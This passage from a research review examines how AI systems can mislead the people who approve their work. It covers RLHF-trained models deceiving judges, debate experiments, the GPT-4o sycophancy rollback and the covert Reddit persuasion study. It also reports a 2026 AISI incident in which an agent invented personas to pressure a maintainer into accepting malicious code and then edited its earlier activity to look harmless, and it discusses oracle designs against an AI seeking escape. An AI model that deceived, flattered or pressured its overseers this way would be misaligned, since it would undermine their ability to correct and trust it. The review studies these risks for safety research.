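Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. The training software had cut each story to roughly a tenth of the average story's length. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the text.

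The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, it gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers. They then gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50. When they used the newer model but kept the stories cut as before, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full stories.

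*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* didn't mention the cuts. Its authors replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that such cuts are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may draw the line between intended and unintended deception differently.

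The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but the critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not show any outputs to people. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time still gives some wrong answers, and these might be more convincing than before. On the programming task, the critics found that the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect on that task.

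It also remains true that the judges accepted far more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right when it had little chance of being right. An AI trained on the approval of councillors who never see a ground survey would be in a similar position. Raters who had the survey and time to read it would reward a different kind of plan.

The human results come from small models now several generations old, and they don't show how often people would accept wrong answers from a model of 2025 or 2026. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some indirect evidence on newer training. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top rating from an evaluator, an increase the paper puts at 48 per cent. All four kinds of misleading language it tracked also became more common, including vague qualifiers and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. On questions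 about politics, the increases ranged from 4 to 10 per cent. These figures don't measure how often the misleading language led people to approve a wrong answer.

### One adviser or two opposed ones

According to the theory of debate, a judge who can't check an AI's work might do better if a second AI argues against it. In the first tests with people, which used human debaters, Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard reading questions.

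Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates. Their 19 participants, including 12 students from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could show the judge short passages from the hidden story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to stop. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

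Judges were right 84 per cent of the time when they watched two humans debate and 74 per cent when they had one human adviser, a difference that was barely statistically significant. When GPT-4 took these roles, judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with a single adviser. The margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 12 points, so debate between AIs could still help.

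A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit with AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one a second model rated most persuasive. The 21 judges were chosen from 30 people for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. They were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent with one adviser and 60 per cent with no help.

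| Experiment | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | about 50% (judges' starting estimates) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 50% (judges' starting estimates) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 61–63% (before advice) | 60% | 70% |

The last row comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which used claims about COVID-19 instead of hidden stories. In every row, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

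Accuracy alone makes the single adviser look more useful than it was. Michael and colleagues also scored judges on their confidence. A judge who gave the right answer a probability p after continuing the debate t times scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who stopped at once and gave each answer 50 per cent scored −1. One who was 90 per cent sure scored about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, before the penalty for extra rounds. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, the only format in which they did better than they would have by not listening at all. They averaged −1.24 with a human adviser, −1.16 with GPT-4 as the adviser and −1.20 in debates between two copies of GPT-4.

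Judges of the human debates were also overconfident. When they were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study were better calibrated. Verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence covered about two thirds of the questions, and 94 per cent of them were correct. A committee could likewise postpone any decision on which its members remain unsure after hearing both sides.

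Some of Khan's judges could question the debaters after each round, but they were no more or less accurate than those who only read a finished debate. Judges made mistakes mostly because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

### Selecting advisers for persuasiveness

Goodhart's law applies when a developer picks the most persuasive of 16 arguments. Khan and colleagues measured the effect of this selection with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. With a single adviser, selecting harder for persuasiveness made the judge less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. They suggest that a chat model already argues well for the truth, so selection improves its arguments more when it has to defend a falsehood.

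In debates, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, perhaps because that debater had better passages to quote. If human judges respond the same way, selecting AIs for persuasiveness is dangerous mainly when nobody argues against the proposer.

Experiments with human debaters suggest the same. Michael and colleagues found that when the only adviser argued for a wrong answer, human advisers misled the judge 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so 13 per cent of the time. Judges did better when GPT-4 was lying (87 per cent right) than when it was telling the truth (74 per cent), apparently because its clumsy lies revealed which answer was wrong. GPT-4 also debated poorly. It quoted about a third as much material per round as people did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates was repetition.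 Debate may therefore have shown no benefit with GPT-4 because judges could usually spot its lies without an opponent's help, and it was too weak an opponent to add much. AI systems have since become much more persuasive, as the trials against elite debaters show.

### Claims on which people already have opinions

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 as their topic because people have firm beliefs about it, unlike the plot of an unfamiliar story. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, and gave them claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Each person judged a claim, spent about 11 minutes with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then judged the claim again.

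Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The difference was large among people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose by 7 points after a debate and fell by 7.5 points with one adviser. Sceptics improved by 7 points with a debate and 5 with one adviser, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

People also judged their own reliability better after a debate than after talking to a single adviser. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between someone's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after talking to one adviser. Always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25, which is better than people did after talking to one adviser.

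With debate, people still judged only about 70 per cent of claims correctly, well below the 84 and 88 per cent in the story experiments.

### When the machine is wrong

People who work with machines often accept the output instead of checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. This does no harm when the machine is right, but an approval scheme exists to catch the cases where it is wrong, and average accuracy hides those cases. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail about their single adviser to show how people did when it was wrong. The table gives the share of people whose final answer was right.

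| | Person was right at first | Person was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the truth | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Adviser argued for a falsehood | 49.3% | 18.9% |

Half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the AI argued against it. Some might have changed their minds anyway, since about 10 per cent of people dropped a right answer even when the AI supported it. Sceptics kept 61 per cent of their right answers when the AI opposed them, compared with 39.5 per cent for people with mainstream views, but there were fewer than 80 sessions in each group.

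Across both columns, people ended up agreeing with the AI in about 84 per cent of cases when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. If an AI submitted 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and people accepted them at these rates, they would accept about 755 right answers and 63 wrong ones. The share of errors would fall from 10 per cent of the submitted answers to just under 8 per cent of the accepted ones, but people would also reject about 145 right answers. In practice, people who knew that the AI was usually right would probably accept more right and wrong answers alike.

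These people read an argument as well as an answer, which is how most AI systems now present their work. Explanations can help a judge find mistakes. Before training, Wen's model produced contradictory arguments that exposed its errors. After training removed the contradictions, the explanations helped persuade people to accept wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led people to adopt faulty reasoning even when the AI's prediction was correct. Khan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that people working with an AI become overconfident, but the judges in Khan's own debates were, if anything, underconfident.

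Paying people more for correct verdicts didn't prevent false approvals. Wen and colleagues paid their readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and paid the programmers up to $9 for a verdict that was both confident and correct. The readers still accepted 65 to 70 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers. There was no unpaid group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the bonuses reduced false approvals a little or not at all.

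Skill probably matters more. In Michael's human debates, each judge in the better half was right at least 90 per cent of the time, and the top two made no mistakes in their combined 36 debates. These figures exaggerate the differences in skill, since some judges in any group will do well by luck. It is also unclear whether the skill is knowing the subject or questioning an adviser well. Wen's programmers accepted fewer wrong outputs than the readers did, but they could run the programs, while the readers could only search a long text.

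Giving judges more time is the most likely remedy. The readers used their full three minutes whichever model they were judging, and the programmers used more than nine of their ten minutes. On the hard QuALITY questions, people with no time limit got 89 per cent right, while those with 45 seconds got less than half right. This comparison overstates the effect of time, because the hard set consists of the questions that the hurried readers failed. None of these experiments tested the effect directly by giving one group of judges three minutes and another an hour to review the same AI output.

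### Why the results differ

Debate with hidden stories succeeded partly because judges could check quotations. When a debater quoted the story, software confirmed that the words were there, and Khan's judges were told to trust only confirmed quotations. Khan and colleagues say that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Wen's readers had the whole text but no such tool, and three minutes weren't enough to check the model's claims about it.

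A genuine quotation can still mislead if key evidence is left out. In 52 per cent of the cases where a single human adviser led the judge to a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. An opponent who has read the same story can supply the missing passage, which may be why debates needed fewer rounds than sessions with a single adviser (2.7 on average, against 4.0). In the tunnel example, a committee would therefore gain little from an opponent who has only the AI's summary. The opponent needs access to the ground survey, and the committee needs a way to confirm that a quoted page is genuine.

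The benefit of debate also depends on how often the single adviser argues for a falsehood. In the experiments it did so half the time, as a deliberate worst case. At the rates in the COVID-19 study, a single adviser who argued for the truth more than about 70 per cent of the time would have led to more right answers than the debates did. Adding an opponent to a reliable AI could therefore make people less accurate on average on everyday questions, since the opponent would usually have to defend something false. But a city should care more about the rare case in which the AI is badly wrong about a tunnel, and when the single adviser argued for a falsehood, people did much worse than they did with a debate.

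The kind of knowledge gap matters too. In the story experiments, the judge had not read the story but could follow any argument about it, and a few sentences often settled the question. Human debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average. The COVID-19 claims depended on scientific papers that a layperson may not be able to assess even when they are quoted correctly. Michael and colleagues warn that their result might not hold when experts reason better than the judge rather than just know more, or when the best arguments on both sides are too complex for the judge to follow. They add that stronger debaters might find dishonest strategies that the students in their study missed.

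Both warnings apply to the traffic model. One page can settle whether the survey found soft ground, but the forecast that the trams will carry 40,000 passengers a day depends on hundreds of assumptions. Each side could quote accurately from the model without ever reaching a line that shows who is right. Barnes and Christiano found arguments of this kind, with flaws that neither debater could locate, when people debated physics. A dishonest debater has much less room to build such an argument when the question is about a short story.

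## Field records of AI influence and human approval

In the experiments on judging AI work, researchers knew which answers were wrong. Records from everyday use cover real decisions by far more people, but they rarely show which answers were wrong. Most of them also come from the company whose system is being studied.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and it started to restore the old version the next day.

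OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each scoring a different aspect of their answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this signal and some other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This fits Goodhart's law, but OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed to the flattery.

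OpenAI's decision to release the update was itself a false approval by the company's own standards. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was also a weak check because it partly measured how often people pressed thumbs-up, and the model had just been trained to get more of those. A city would make the same mistake if it trained an AI on councillors' reactions to draft plans and then tested it by asking whether councillors liked its plans.

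OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The company did not say how many of them used the new version, how often its answers were sycophantic, or whether those answers led anyone to make a worse decision. The episode is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer, but it tells us almost nothing about how much flattery changes users' behavior.

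### Handing over judgement

Anthropic has published rates for a related problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, an AI model read the conversations and rated how likely each was to distort the user's judgement. It looked for three kinds of distortion: believing something false, adopting a value judgement that isn't really the user's own, and acting against one's own values.

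| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A severe rating for beliefs meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. For actions, it meant that the user had handed over many decisions in different parts of life. The table shows how often harm was possible, but signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and to have acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600, for example by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted.

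These last figures may be too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the AI. Errors by the rating model could also make the figures too high. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but even a tiny rate of false alarms can substantially inflate a count of rare events. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases in the first row.

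The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If the severe cases in the first row were spread evenly across users, someone with 500 conversations a year would have about a one in three chance of at least one severe case that year. The cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, since they were more common when users were in distress or strongly attached to the AI. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't check this.

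The share of conversations rated moderate or severe varied widely by topic. According to Anthropic, it was more than 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, about 3 per cent for law and government, and well under 1 per cent for software development.

In most of the cases that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude wasn't arguing for a position, unlike the AI in the persuasion trials. Users asked what to do, whether they were in the right or what to write, and usually accepted the answer without objecting. This suggests that some judges would approve an AI's proposal without needing to be persuaded.

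Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed. A developer who relied on these ratings would find out about errors that users notice, but would also be rewarded for errors that go unnoticed.

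The people who press these buttons may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Sharma and colleagues tested the training risk more directly. They invented 360 conversations in which a user invites Claude to take over a judgement, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and picked the answers that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest. This selection did not clearly change the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. Training on that reward model therefore probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't solve it either.

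### A hidden experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who didn't know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and counted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. The AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, a second model had guessed the recipient's age, politics and other personal details from their earlier posts.

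In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. If that is right, it answers one doubt about the persuasion trials, because the forum's users weren't paid to read the arguments. But the comparison with human commenters wasn't randomised. People on the forum choose which posts to answer, and many write only a quick line or two. The invented identities may also have made the AI's comments more persuasive, since people give weight to what a counsellor says about abuse. And everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments, unlike a councillor who opposes the tunnel.

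The reaction to the experiment makes it unlikely that anyone will run a similar one to settle these questions. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and its members had not consented to an experiment. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment by hand and that the knowledge was worth the small risk. Reddit announced legal action, and the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish, so the result has never been peer reviewed.

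### An agent that wanted a yes

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to influence a real person who had the power to approve its work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had internet access and that AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse in order to see what the models could do. One agent, based on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source program. Changes to the program needed a maintainer's consent, so the agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

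A maintainer refused an AI agent's proposal. When the proposal was questioned in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found forbidden actions in 10 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no forbidden actions in their 44 runs. The ten runs include other kinds of forbidden action, such as planting hidden instructions for other AI systems, so this count doesn't measure how often an agent will try to influence an approver. Some tasks were also set up wrongly, which led the agents to believe they couldn't succeed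 within the rules.

One refusal proves that a person can withstand this kind of pressure and that the final human check was worth having, but it is very weak evidence of how often people would refuse. Even if the agent's approach worked on 95 per cent of maintainers, the first one it tried would have a 5 per cent chance of refusing. We would need about 59 refusals in a row, from maintainers picked at random, to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 in 20 would give in. An agent that can choose from many projects might need to succeed only once.

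The maintainer also had advantages that the transport committee lacks. Open-source maintainers expect strangers to send them bad code, and they can inspect or test it. The committee's AI would be an official adviser that had been right about many other things, and a flaw in a traffic forecast may not show up in any test. But councillors meet their colleagues in person, so it would be harder for an AI to surround them with invented supporters.

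AISI noticed the incident through unusual network traffic, up to three days after the behaviour began. It might not have detected an agent this way if the agent had sent only ordinary, polite messages. AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the cases.

Outside experts drew different lessons in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. A professor at the Santa Fe Institute thought that the agent had done the hacking it was asked to do, and that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, was more worried, because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers that have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. AISI can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real, but the maintainer faced the same pressure either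 way.

AISI has since built a test of this behaviour using a simulated internet. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive users in that test. Such a test can measure how often an AI tries to deceive users, but not how often it would succeed with real people. Levy and colleagues also surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely about how effective AI persuasion of overseers would be. For one case, their estimates of the added risk of a bad decision ranged from under 5 to over 30 percentage points.

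### How programmers supervise their agents

Most people who approve an AI's actions receive a long series of requests, nearly all of them harmless, and face no such pressure. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

Anthropic has also published figures on how users' habits change with experience. New users let the agent work without asking for permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had completed about 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

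That could mean better or worse supervision. A programmer who no longer reads fifty trivial requests may have more attention left for the one that matters. But stepping in requires noticing the problem in time, and the agent may permanently delete a file before anyone looks. The figures don't show how many interruptions prevented a mistake, and experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. People who had bad experiences with the agent may also have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group.

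*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises research in which experienced developers took shortcuts when they supervised coding agents. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and they assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail in the cases that reviewers are supposed to catch, such as the programs in Wen's experiment that passed every test the judges wrote and were still wrong.

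Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent gradually makes people worse at it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. They also warn of a loop in which careless approvals become training data and train the next model to treat careless approval as enough. Their paper argues for a position, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. It doesn't measure how quickly, or how far, people who supervise coding agents lose their skills.

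### Officials and doctors

Public authorities had similar experiences with much simpler software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the program, but according to ministry figures they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Critics suspected that the clerks had too little time to reconsider a result and feared having to justify a change to their supervisors.

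This may be automation bias, which laboratory experiments have found, but the figure alone can't prove it, because nobody had independently assessed the same people to find out how many the program had put in the wrong group. If the critics were right about supervisors, some clerks may have noticed mistakes and left them uncorrected, and training those clerks to be more sceptical would have achieved little.

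Medicine offers better data because doctors can sometimes find out what is really there. A study at four Polish endoscopy centres compared colonoscopies from before and after the centres introduced an AI program that points out possible growths. It included only procedures in which doctors worked without the program. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

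The researchers suspected that the doctors had come to rely on the program and had become less attentive without it. That would be serious for an approval scheme, since a reviewer who can't find a fault alone is unlikely to notice when the AI misses it. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because the program may find more growths than the doctors now miss without it.

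### Two explanations for the same approval rate

A high approval rate can mean that the proposals are good, or that people have stopped checking them. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, g the share of good proposals that people approve, and f the share of bad ones that they approve. Then

approval rate = (1 − b)g + bf.

One published number isn't enough to work out three unknown ones. Each of the following cases has 1,000 requests from a coding agent and an approval rate of 97 per cent.

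| | Bad requests | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Number of bad requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user, unreliable agent | 30 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| User who doesn't read, unreliable agent | 30 | 97% | 97% | about 29 |
| User who doesn't read, reliable agent | 1 | 97% | 97% | about 1 |

In the first case the user catches all 30 bad requests, which would go through without the approval step. In the other two the approval step does almost nothing, although in the third this hardly matters as long as the agent stays reliable. If a new version of the agent made more mistakes, or if someone hijacked it, a careful user's approval rate would drop, while the rate of a user who doesn't read the requests would stay at 97 per cent.

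The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to plant bad requests that can do no damage. Twenty are enough for a rough answer. A user who catches 90 per cent of bad requests would reject about 18, whereas one who approves 97 per cent of everything would probably reject at most one. The planted requests have to resemble real ones, and users who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

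Someone could also re-examine a random sample of approved requests. In the second case, a thorough review of 100 approvals would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad request. It would find none in the first case and probably none in the third, so a clean sample shows that little harm is getting through but not whether the user's checking is the reason. Reviewing the rejected requests as well would help, because the careful user's rejections would all be justified, while almost all of those made by the user who doesn't read would be mistakes.

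The time people take to approve a command is easier to record but harder to interpret. A user who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it, but one who takes a minute may have been doing something else. An expert may also need only a moment to recognise a routine command.

Single users can't do most of this themselves, because they don't know which bad requests they missed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual outputs from people who look for patterns across many of them, and only the second group could estimate f. The developer of a coding agent can analyze millions of approvals. A city deciding on one tunnel has a single vote, so it would have to compare its decisions with those of other cities over many years to learn how often its committees approve a plan they shouldn't.

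## Approval procedures that limit the influence of the proposer

A city can't learn much from a single vote on a tunnel, so it has to choose a sound procedure in advance. It can restrict what the AI says, change what the councillors vote on, or protect their judgement while they decide.

### Answers from a short list

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the siren world, later proposed a low-bandwidth oracle with O'Rourke in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle is an AI that acts only by answering questions, and this one has to pick each answer from a list that people have checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that its goal is to escape, and that at least one possible message would get people to release it. The AI can't send that message unless it is on the list.

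An AI that must choose its answer from a list of 1,024 can transmit at most 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no choices distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 messages. In the 2026 persuasion trials, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, or roughly 1,700 characters. English text carries about one bit per character by a common rough estimate, so a reply of that length carries about 1,700 bits. That makes about 2^1,700 possible replies, a number with more than 500 digits. People can read 1,024 answers in advance and delete any that worry them, but they can't do that for every possible reply of this length.

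With such a short message, the AI can't show pictures, answer a councillor's objection or build an argument over weeks. But the city also loses most of what it wanted from the AI, because a plan of several hundred pages won't fit. Its planners could instead write down ten yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build the tunnel, and ask the AI which of the 1,024 combinations would work best. The AI still couldn't explain its choice, warn about ground conditions or suggest a bus lane that nobody had thought of.

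The list also doesn't stop a hostile AI from picking the worst plan on it. If one in 100 of the planners' combinations has a serious hidden flaw, the list contains about ten flawed plans. As with quantilizers and constrained searches, the safety of a short list depends on how safe the options are that people put on it.

Asking repeated questions weakens the protection that short answers provide. About 170 answers of 10 bits each can carry as much information as one 294-word reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which people are sure that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle picks from 32 safe messages, but some of the 1,024 possible combinations may be dangerous. The method is safe only if people can verify and reward the first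 half before they ask for the second. For the same reason, an oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. Otherwise, the oracle could spread a harmful message over several answers.

A short answer can also become true because people act on it. If an oracle names the district where property prices will rise most, buyers may buy there and drive the prices up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

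### Predictions for a world in which nobody reads them

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers. It hides a small, random share of them from everyone, and an automatic system later compares each hidden answer with what really happened. The AI earns a reward only for these hidden answers. If o is its prediction and F the true result, the reward could be

−(F − o)² if the answer stays hidden, and 0 if people read it.

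An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, so the AI does best by predicting accurately what will happen if nobody reads the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested whether a small neural network could learn to predict the profits that 26 invented companies would make without its influence. When people saw a prediction, the company made 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict the original profits, as intended.

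This kind of error is welcome when the prediction is a warning. If an oracle predicts that the tunnel will cost twice the budget, the city should be able to prevent the overrun. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and describes a version in which the hiding happens only inside the AI's planning calculation.

The original design works only for questions that a machine can score. Training an oracle on tunnel costs would require the city to build some tunnels without reading the forecasts, then wait years for the results. A question like "Is this a good plan?" has no measurable answer. The design also removes only the reward for manipulation, so an AI that pursued some other goal could still write a manipulative answer in case people read it.

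### Proofs that a program checks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the AI-box game, discussed an even narrower oracle. People choose a mathematical statement, the AI looks for a proof, and a simple program checks any proof it submits. People see only whether a proof passed. If the checking program is correct, the AI can't make them accept a false statement, however persuasive the AI is. The AI can still withhold a proof it has found, so a negative result doesn't show that the statement is false.

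The difficulty is finding useful questions. Researchers often spend more effort working out which theorem they need than proving it. If they let the AI suggest theorems, it regains much of the influence that the design removed.

A city could use machine-checked proofs for a few parts of its plan, for example to verify that the signalling software never sends two trams in opposite directions along the same track. But no proof can establish that the city needs trams. A proof about the tunnel would also depend on assumptions about the ground, so if the survey behind them was poor, the tunnel could be in the wrong place even though the proof was valid.

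### Approving actions instead of outcomes

In Armstrong's original scheme, people approved whole futures. Paul Christiano instead proposed a system that seeks approval for its next action. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an AI, Arthur, that predicts how its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the move Hugh thinks is good, even if another move would be more likely to win.

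The quality of Arthur's decisions is therefore limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able. The proposal partly makes up for this by using Hugh's hypothetical judgement. Arthur can act on what Hugh would say after several hours with assistants and powerful computers, without the real Hugh having to spend that time. Hugh also doesn't need to understand the entire future of the world, as he would to choose safely between Armstrong's designs.

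According to Arbital, mistakes should do less damage under this arrangement. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly but won't fight to keep a wrong goal. The mistake should soon be obvious unless Hugh also approves of actions that hide it.

The scale Hugh uses to rate actions can change which one Arthur chooses. Suppose Arthur has to choose between a bridge with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and a long detour, and he thinks Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh rates the better action 1 and the other 0, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. But if Hugh gives 0.9 for an unnecessary detour and −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the bridge's expected rating drops to −0.01 and Arthur takes the detour. A committee that scores planners on how often they were right would encourage the same kind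 of gamble with the tunnel.

The proposal doesn't solve the problem of false approval. An AI that looks for the highest rating may find actions that Hugh rates highly because he misunderstands them. Arbital suggests making Arthur's internal decisions depend on approval too, so that he wouldn't search for Hugh's mistakes unless Hugh would approve of the search. It is unclear whether anyone can build an intelligent system in which every internal decision depends on approval. Hugh's priorities might also change if he reflects for a long time, so Arbital recommends asking what he would say after a few hours under normal conditions.

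*Paul's research agenda FAQ* raises the objection that such an AI might learn only to appear helpful. It proposes picking some of the AI's actions at random, questioning the AI thoroughly about its reasons, and punishing it severely for any that seem subversive. The penalty has to be larger when the checks are rarer or weaker. If reviewers examine one action in 100 and recognise half of the deceptions they examine, they catch one deception in 200, so the penalty has to be more than 200 times what the AI gains from a deception. No penalty will help if the AI's reasons contain a flaw that nobody can locate, as in the physics debates.

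### Rewarding steps before their results are known

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a related idea in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI for the total result of a series of steps. An early step that makes a later reward easier to get therefore pays off, even if it does so by spoiling the evaluation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each step separately. At step i, ordinary training maximises

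rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …,

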